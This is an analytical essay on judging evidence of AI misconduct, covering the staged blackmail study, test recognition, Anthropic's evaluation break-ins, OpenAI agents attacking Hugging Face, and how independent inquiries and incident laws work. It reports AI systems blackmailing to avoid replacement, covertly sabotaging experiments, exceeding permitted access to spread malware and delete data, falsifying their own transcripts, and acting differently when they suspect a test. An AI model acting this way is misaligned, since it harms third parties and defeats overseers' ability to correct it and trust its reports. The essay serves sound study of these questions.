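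The researchers arranged everything in this test, including the instructions for the attack. Anyone unimpressed by the 38% figure can therefore correctly object that people staged the test. Only a spontaneous incident would rule out that objection. Most of the evidence people cite in this debate falls between fully staged and fully spontaneous.

### From script to ordinary use

In a scripted demonstration, people tell a model to do something harmful and it does. This can show that the model is able to do it, but not that it would without being told to. In one widely cited experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that this fits the mundane explanation that models follow instructions.

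Some scripted incidents are mistaken for spontaneous ones. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes how the model, posing as a blind person, tried to get a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People often retell this as a deception the model came up with alone. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. They add that it is unclear what other hints the model received, because the prompts and transcript are not public.

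In an artificial test, researchers invent a situation in which doing harm would be useful, then watch whether the model does it. The result can prove that the model will do harm without being told to in at least one situation, but how often it does so depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the situation.

Sometimes an AI's actions during a test reach beyond the test environment, as they did in OpenAI's test in July. People chose the task in such a case without choosing the victim. The case shows that the behaviour can happen outside a laboratory and do real damage.

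Only harm that an agent causes in ordinary use, and that its user did not want, shows directly what the public should expect. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public sources for such cases because behaviour seen in tests may not occur elsewhere. They found nearly 700, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), including cases where agents deleted emails and files without permission. The total depends on the standard used, since METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases of agents clearly acting against a user's intention. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each harmful one.

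Hardly anyone has properly recorded unstaged behaviour in ordinary use, either, whereas tests produce complete records of staged behaviour. In one case, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. No researcher had set this up, but outsiders could not see what the agent's owner had told it to do.

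### The blackmail study and its critics

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 is the best-known artificial test. It gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers access to the emails of a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). In a more extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

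The researchers cautioned that they had deliberately limited the options and "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace would usually offer other ways out. They called the lethal version "extremely contrived". But they argued that such consistency across developers pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's quirk. That claim is at the third level of agreement.

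Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest utterance was a 16-sign request for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and funding for the field then collapsed.

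They see the same faults in research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. Much of it relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control groups, and a small, close-knit group of people who already expected dangerous AI wrote most of it. As a control, they suggest that when a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down, researchers check whether it also wavers between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it does, the wavering is ordinary behaviour that only looks alarming because of the shutdown scenario.

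Similar blackmail rates across many developers' models could reflect a shared dangerous tendency, or a scenario that left so little choice that almost any model would resort to blackmail. Without a version that applies equal pressure but has a harmless way out, we cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Defenders of the study accept that it cannot show how often models would blackmail people in practice, but reply that it was openly presented as a stress test. They argue that if a developer claims its model always follows certain rules, a single clear violation refutes the claim, even without a control group. They are right, but very few sceptics ever believed that models always follow the rules.

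The two sides also disagree about a comparison with acting. Summerfield and colleagues observe that playing a gangster convincingly does not make an actor likely to hurt people at home. The defenders answer that users only ever deal with the character a model is playing, so the character's conduct is what matters. An actor also knows that the gun is a prop, so whether the comparison is reassuring depends on whether an AI agent can tell a staged situation from a real one.

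Researchers also search for alarming cases, which weakens the evidence from any one they find. Suppose a harmless model misbehaves in 1% of invented scenarios because some are confusing. Researchers who try 200 scenarios have an 87% chance of finding at least one alarming transcript (1 − 0.99^200). Even if they were certain to find one in a dangerous model, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.87, or about 1.15. A sceptic would learn far more from the number of scenarios that produced nothing than from the worst transcript.

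In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by the blackmail study's lead author, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say openly that they searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models. In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had tuned the scenario mainly on Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 interfered only openly, in 8 of 20 runs, so the scenario alone cannot explain Gemini's secrecy. Comparing models partly serves as a control group, but it gives stronger evidence of a fault in one model than of a general danger.

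### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

Good results are weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests. If a model does no harm in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harm in such situations is below about 0.3%. If it recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. Publicity makes the problem worse. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) replicated two scenarios from the blackmail study, and the models mostly refused or hedged. That may reflect real improvement, but developers have also had a year to train their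 models on a famous example. The paper ends by calling for harder and less public scenarios.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because harming an imaginary company hurts nobody. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. The models were correct, so these runs are weak evidence of what they would do to real people.

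Sceptics have questioned whether models recognise tests at all. Early evidence showed that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with image software that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones but cannot detect where its own computer is. Models now often write, unprompted, that they might be in a test while they are working on a task, which weakens the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs. But what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment at similar rates whether or not it mentioned a test, in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8.

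### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 records of its own hacking tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, it disclosed three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it disclosed a fourth that the first search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

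An outside firm, Irregular, had built all four tests. In each, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the instructions set no limits on where to look.

| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise, but never simulated |
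| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malware that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a login leaked by one of them | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into a system that happened to be near its target on the network | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

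The Mythos 5 case is the most serious. The model planned to plant malware on PyPI, the public site where most people get Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Early on, it wrote that doing this to the real PyPI would not be okay, but then it decided that the internet it was using was a simulation.

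In July Anthropic accepted this explanation. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew that judgment and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Two experiments contributed to the change. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps. In the second, the researchers reran the moment before the model committed to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in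 about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit message that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the malware by that route.

This is relevant to the comparison with actors. The model could tell a real gun from a prop when asked about the gun alone, but during the scene it kept calling the gun a prop. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this, because models train largely in simulations and may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

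### Did anyone arrange the harm?

Those who deny that the incidents were spontaneous can point to how much people arranged. Anthropic ordered an attack, switched off the usual safeguards and gave the models false information about where they were. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task but could not, because the command for giving up did not work. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the cases as failures of containment, as he had treated OpenAI's. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stresses that none of it would have happened without prompting. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything.

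The case for calling the incidents spontaneous is that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open, and nobody told a model to attack a security company, hunt for cryptocurrency or delete a stranger's records. False information about the internet cannot excuse Opus 4.7, because it wrote that its target was a real website with real users. When researchers added a notice to the target's system forbidding access, the model's rate of action against the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. So the model could respond to a lack of permission, but it almost never checked whether it had permission.

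In its tests that July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provided internet access deliberately. It found 19 actions beyond the permitted limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. Some prompts were faulty here too, but in some runs agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, according to Scientific American. An impossible task or an accidental connection therefore cannot fully explain the behavior.

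By the definition used here, only the overreach was spontaneous, because the agents had orders to attack. The incidents are good evidence that agents ordered to attack one target may attack others, but much weaker evidence that an agent doing bookkeeping would attack anyone. A sceptic can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second. The intrusion into Hugging Face has the same limitation.

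Anthropic has investigated part of that gap by giving models simulated jobs in ordinary software work that they could not finish without crossing a boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the tendency is not confined to hacking exercises. Advocates can cite the two high figures, and sceptics can cite Mythos 5.1's result as a sign that developers can train the behaviour away. However, all three results come from staged tests, which a model may have recognised as staged.

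### Who gains from an alarming incident

When an incident is staged, sceptics can also ask who staged it and why. A member of Anthropic's alignment team has said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). This candid description of advocacy does not make the results false, but sceptics can infer from it that somebody chose the scenario for its effect.

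Others suspect that such disclosures are marketing. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, summarised Anthropic's July announcement as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But alarming disclosures also attract hostile headlines, which may discourage companies from being open, as Fortune (2025) observed after an earlier report on Claude's blackmail.

Anthropic's disclosures fit poorly with boasting. In July the company stressed that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In September it admitted that it had left some alignment training out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because staff found that version more usable, and called this a mistake. A firm trying to impress customers would be unlikely to volunteer either point. A political motive is more plausible, because the September assessment also cites the incidents in support of slower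 AI development, which Anthropic already favoured. That preference gave the company a reason to publicise and interpret the incidents as it did, but it is not evidence that the company caused them.

Someone might stage an incident to win support for a policy. A campaigner for a treaty could give an AI agent a stolen password and an aggressive goal, wait for it to break in somewhere, and then delete the instructions. A company that wanted a ban on freely downloadable models could do the same with such a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects interested parties to work towards ending or prolonging a treaty on AI whatever the true level of risk. If governments announced which kind of incident would lead them to negotiate, they would create a similar incentive before a treaty existed.

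How an incident came to light is good evidence of whether it was staged, because provoking one to influence policy only works if people notice it. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January and stayed unknown until August, and the two victims the company had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. This suggests that nobody arranged the break-ins as propaganda.

To rule out staging more generally, investigators would need everything that people gave the agent, including its instructions, stored notes and training, in copies made before anyone discovered the incident. Instructions alone are not enough because somebody can train a tendency into a model and then give it an innocent task, as the model with the 38% attack rate shows. Investigators would also need to know how many similar runs had ended without incident and who had known about any security hole. Other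 people should then repeat the task with models from several developers, with normal safeguards on and an honest way to finish or give up.

Suppose an agent doing a firm's accounts broke into a supplier's system under those conditions, the supplier discovered it, and agents from three rival developers did the same at a measurable rate when the test was repeated. A sceptic who still thought the break-in was staged would have to suspect all four developers. But the company whose agent did the damage holds most of the records needed to establish these facts.

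## Independent verification

A company can let outsiders examine its records, but how much their report should change a doubter's mind depends on the terms of the examination. Paul, the reader who distrusted AI companies, thought there was a 40% chance that a company would announce an attack by its agents even if none had happened. The announcement therefore raised his probability that AI poses a general danger only from 5% to 8%. Suppose he thinks that outside investigators would always confirm a real attack, and would confirm an invented one only 1% of the time. After their report, he would be about 93% sure that the attack had happened, and his probability of a general danger would rise to about 48%, close to the 51% he would reach if he were certain of the attack.

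Paul worries that the company is exaggerating, and many advocates that it is hiding the worst. For both sides to accept an inquiry, it has to rule out each possibility.

### Six tests of independence

We can judge an inquiry by asking who chose the investigators, who paid them, who set the scope, who held the data, who could redact the report, and whether the investigators could rerun the AI system.

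Payment is the most familiar of these tests but probably not the most important. American national banks pay the fees that fund their federal examiners, yet the examiners are still fairly independent because a bank cannot choose them, dismiss them or decide what they read. Scope and data matter more, since a report can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. An investigator who sees only one week of records can truthfully report finding no problems, even if problems occurred during the rest of the year. Running the system repeatedly matters because it shows what an agent tends to do, which a record of one run cannot.

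On 28 July 2026, METR published its own standard for such inquiries. METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Six days at OpenAI

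The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for the inquiry that METR and Redwood Research carried out into the Hugging Face attack. The terms fell well short of that standard.

| Test | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | OpenAI |
| Who paid them? | No fee, but OpenAI gave them free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions |
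| Who held the data? | OpenAI, which supplied about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board |
| Who could redact? | OpenAI, for anything not already public except the general terms |
| Could they run the system again? | Not the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had encrypted and locked away |

The investigation officially covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material came from the last week of that period. It left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. At OpenAI's request, they did consider whether the test itself had contributed. A finding that it had could shift some of the blame to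 the test's designers.

The plan was for a two-day visit. METR started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then asked for more and received another 200. On a second visit, the investigators checked how much was missing by picking 100 random messages from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to read a nearly complete set. They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

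The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they used the free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had played a small part in the attack, read it for them. They could not rule out that the model misled them, and they caught it describing one agent's disguised attack code without making clear that the disguise was deceptive. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators thought this reliance on AI could weaken their investigation. The credits are therefore a problem more because they tied the inquiry to OpenAI's own product than because they were a gift.

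OpenAI also let the report quote only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from cuts marked in the text. This safeguard is useful because readers would know about any serious cut. But one of the marked cuts concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and an explanation of the agents' behaviour would probably have to start there.

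### The critics and the investigators' defence

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Fortune (2026) reports that he compared it to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage, with only a few days to read the documents. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited that article in a letter asking Sam Altman whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything. A week earlier, Representative Greg Casar (2026) had complained to Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the logs.

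The investigators concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and METR and Redwood call the inquiry an excellent precedent because OpenAI shared so many transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make this much public. The terms were also better than for an earlier review of OpenAI's safety testing, when METR (2025) needed the company's approval to publish.

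The findings suggest that the investigators acted in good faith, because they made the incident look larger and stranger than OpenAI's first account had and contradicted the early explanation that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. There is now little reason to doubt that the agents worked together on a large scale. But the report is very poor evidence that nothing worse happened in the months and systems it did not cover.

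It may not satisfy Paul, either. He could object that an alarming report is good publicity for a company selling powerful models, and that METR and Redwood exist because people worry about dangerous AI. David Sacks says he would accept audits by truly independent auditors, and someone with his views may well want auditors independent of both the safety movement and the companies.

Staff may also be less open next time. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. In October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had been involved in its investigation of the attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*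 (2026). OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who remember the firings will probably hesitate to volunteer information to outsiders.

### Records outside the company's control

Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to publish. Its technical account came out on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's, and included code and evidence from its own systems, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's report was almost all text and omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

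A victim's records are especially strong evidence because the responsible company can't select or redact them. If an agent falsifies its own transcripts on the developer's computers, the victim's logs are unaffected. But intruders with administrator rights can alter logs on machines they control, so the most reliable copies are those the victim has already sent elsewhere.

Records from two parties with different interests are stronger evidence than either set alone. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and METR found in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access that day. But a victim can see only the commands that reach its machines, not the instructions or training behind them. Its logs are strong evidence that the event happened and that AI agents carried it out, but weak evidence of a general danger.

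Evidence of an incident sometimes comes from outsiders. Swedish instruments, for example, detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced an accident. In late August 2026, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the internet for signs of stray AI agents. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used the site to trade answers on a timed test. Other volunteers kept finding similar sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

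OpenAI replied that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This was correct under the scope OpenAI had set. People with no access to the company had found the activity, which investigators inside the company had no mandate to look for.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

A government that controls the records can maintain a false account for much longer. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials said people had eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had released anthrax spores into the air. Such a release would have suggested a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty provided no inspectors.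 A state could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The meat story seemed reasonable, because people do catch anthrax from meat and the disease occurred among livestock in the region. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented their evidence to American scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found their account plausible, and so did many of his colleagues. They also had some reason to distrust the American government, because Meselson had helped to show that "yellow rain", which it had called a Soviet-supplied toxin weapon, was probably bee droppings. Many American officials still believed there had been a leak.

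The 1988 presentations would have failed most of the six tests. The Soviet government had chosen the speakers and the material, and the KGB had confiscated hospital records in Sverdlovsk. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept autopsy notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in May 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died farther out along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. Contaminated meat could not easily explain this pattern. The team published its results in *Science* in November 1994, more than fifteen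 years after the leak.

The truth came out because two people had kept evidence without the government's knowledge, including preserved tissue that lasts for decades, and because that government then ceased to exist. An inquiry into an AI company cannot count on either. Investigators also need the power to stop the company from deleting its logs, which can take only seconds.

### Who could investigate better?

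Evaluators who already work inside a company can see records before anyone has a reason to delete them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of a version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

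Unlike banks, these companies chose their examiners. Advocates may trust what embedded evaluators find but will worry about what the evaluators cannot publish. A sceptic who distrusts METR has no more reason to believe it once its staff are embedded at Anthropic, and Chinese officials are unlikely to rely on American nonprofits invited in by American companies.

METR had to rely on requests, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, can issue subpoenas. The board is also separate from the agency that regulates airlines. American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes. Experts at the Institute for Law & AI have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). *A proposal for an incident regime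 that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let a government agency obtain information about an incident's causes, including through extensive access to query the model.

Such an agency could pass all six tests if it could also make companies preserve records and models. American sceptics would probably find it easier to trust than METR, especially if a president they supported had appointed its members. Advocates would like its powers, but some would doubt that a government determined to beat China would publish bad news about a leading American developer. China would also have doubts about an American agency.

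The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would rely on licensed private organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A Fortune article (2026) praises the bill for creating a market for independent oversight. This approach may appeal to sceptics who dislike government agencies. But if developers could choose and pay their verifiers, the most lenient verifiers would attract the most business. Banks could similarly shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

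Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission may struggle to investigate internal tests. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking. Many advocates would welcome a Commission inquiry, but Americans who regard European technology law as an attack on American companies would dismiss its findings.

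Including Chinese experts on an international panel would make its findings harder for Beijing to reject. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but it reviews existing research and cannot enter a company. A panel could be given that power only with the consent of the states concerned, and they could withdraw it. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN-backed investigation's mandate after the investigators found that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin. A panel whose membership is more widely trusted is also likely to get less access. Washington would be unlikely to let Chinese experts query an unreleased OpenAI model, or Beijing to let Americans inspect a laboratory that works with its army.

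Aviation has a partial solution. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation because the accident had happened there, and American investigators took part because Boeing had built the aircraft. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France, where specialists extracted the data. After an AI incident, the victim's country could similarly lead the investigation and send the victim's logs to a third country, where experts from rival states could examine identical copies. China might still reject an American explanation of why the agents had attacked, but its researchers could test that explanation by giving Chinese agents the same task in a sealed copy of the system.

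## Severity and damage across borders

Even a good inquiry usually leaves some doubt about what caused an incident, and governments often have to decide whether to act before anyone can resolve it. Severity matters mostly for that decision, because the size of a harm is poor evidence of its cause. A blackout that leaves ten million people without power could result from an AI agent's mistake, a storm or a faulty software update. If all three are equally likely to produce a blackout of that size, the number of people affected doesn't help identify the cause. But the more harm another such event could do, the less sure a government needs to be about the cause before it acts.

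### The confidence needed to act

Consider a measure that costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the loss will be L, and the measure would prevent a share r of it. Someone who gives the danger a probability of p should expect the measure to save p × r × L. It is therefore worth its cost if p is above a threshold:

p* = C/(rL)

If the measure costs 100 and would prevent half of a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking only if the probability of the danger is above 100/(0.5 × 1,000), or 20%. A sceptic who puts the probability at 5% should oppose it. If the loss would be 5,000, the threshold falls to 4%, and the sceptic and an advocate who puts the probability at 60% should both support the measure, even though they still disagree about how likely the danger is.

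L is a future loss, since no measure can prevent damage that has already happened. An incident's severity matters because it changes people's estimates of how much damage the next one could do. A mild incident can lower those estimates, as the intrusion into Hugging Face seems to have done for Tyler Cowen. Suppose a report of a mild incident raises a sceptic's probability from 5% to 17%. With a loss of 1,000, the sceptic would expect the measure to save about 85, which is close to its cost of 100. If the mild outcome also leads the sceptic to halve the estimated loss, the expected saving is only about 43.

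The sceptics' main objections affect different parts of the formula. People who think the danger is overstated assign a low value to p or L. Fear of abuse raises C, which includes the risk that a cartel or a hostile government will capture the rule. Doubts about enforcement lower r. With a loss of 5,000, either raising C to 500 or cutting r to 0.1 would bring the threshold back to 20%. Severe harm can outweigh these objections but leaves them unresolved.

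An advocate could also use the formula to justify a costly measure against almost any imaginable disaster. If L is a million, the threshold is 0.02%. Sceptics are right to distrust a made-up figure for L, but after a severe incident they can at least count part of the loss.

### How much harm the law requires

Lawmakers have already had to decide how much harm is enough to involve the government, if only for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or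 a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the number of victims at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment introduced in January 2026, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with California's figures, which lowered the number to 50. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York probably made the change to match California rather than because anyone had found that 50 was the right number.

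The EU's AI Act lists four kinds of harm that make an incident "serious", using almost no numbers, and a single death is enough to qualify. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the list in full.

| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
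| Damage to property | More than $1 billion | "Serious" harm, with no figure |
| Other harm | None | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; serious harm to the environment |
| Time to report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases |

The American figures define catastrophic risk, but developers must also report some smaller events. These include any death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

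In the EU, the deadline for reporting an incident is ten days if AI may have caused a death, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, allows only two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". Widespread infringement is a legal test of damage across borders, covering breaches of EU law that harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where the breach took place or the provider is established, as SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* sets out.

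None of the incidents examined so far comes near 50 victims or, as far as anyone has reported, a billion dollars in damage. The intrusion into Hugging Face matches California's description of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but nobody reported an injury. The incident might still count as deception of a developer, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records during a test meant to measure hacking, not deceit. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and that this did not make a disaster with 50 victims more likely.

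The Mexican breach fits California's definition even less well, because a person directed it throughout. In Europe, the theft of so much personal data could well have counted as a violation of fundamental rights.

Suicides linked to chatbots show how much depends on the kind of harm. In California, a death counts by itself only if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control, and a developer may still have full control of a chatbot that encourages a suicide. In the EU, one death is enough, but Article 73 requires reporting only for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty.

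An incident with more than 50 victims would be hard for anyone to dismiss as trivial, but waiting for one means that many people must first die or be seriously injured. A threshold of one death will be met often, usually by incidents that few people would take to a treaty conference.

### Harm that falls on other countries

Damage across borders strengthens the case for international rules because the country that could prevent the harm may not be the one that suffers it. The earlier measure costs 100 and prevents half of a loss of 5,000. The developer's home country would pay the whole cost but suffer only 1,000 of the loss. Its government's threshold is 20% if it counts only its own country's losses and 4% if it counts everyone's.

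At a probability of 10%, that government could accept all the evidence, act sensibly in its own interest and still leave its neighbours exposed to a danger worth removing. The neighbours cannot legislate for the developer's country, but they can offer to share the cost, or they can all agree on a common rule. This supports the fourth level of agreement, that national law cannot contain the danger, and the argument holds even if nobody has been careless.

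Damage across borders also matters for practical reasons. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, set out in full the scheme under which the ricin plot and the Grok images were hard to judge. They think an incident may need an international response if it has harmed several countries, because no single authority can then see or control enough of what is happening. It may also need one if stopping the harm requires action in another country, or if permanent damage in one country affects others that depend on it, such as corrupted data in a financial market that foreign banks use.

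A country may also have no legal power to make a foreign developer fix its system. This gap is closest to the advocates' argument, but Gomez and colleagues say it justifies only an alert, their weaker response.

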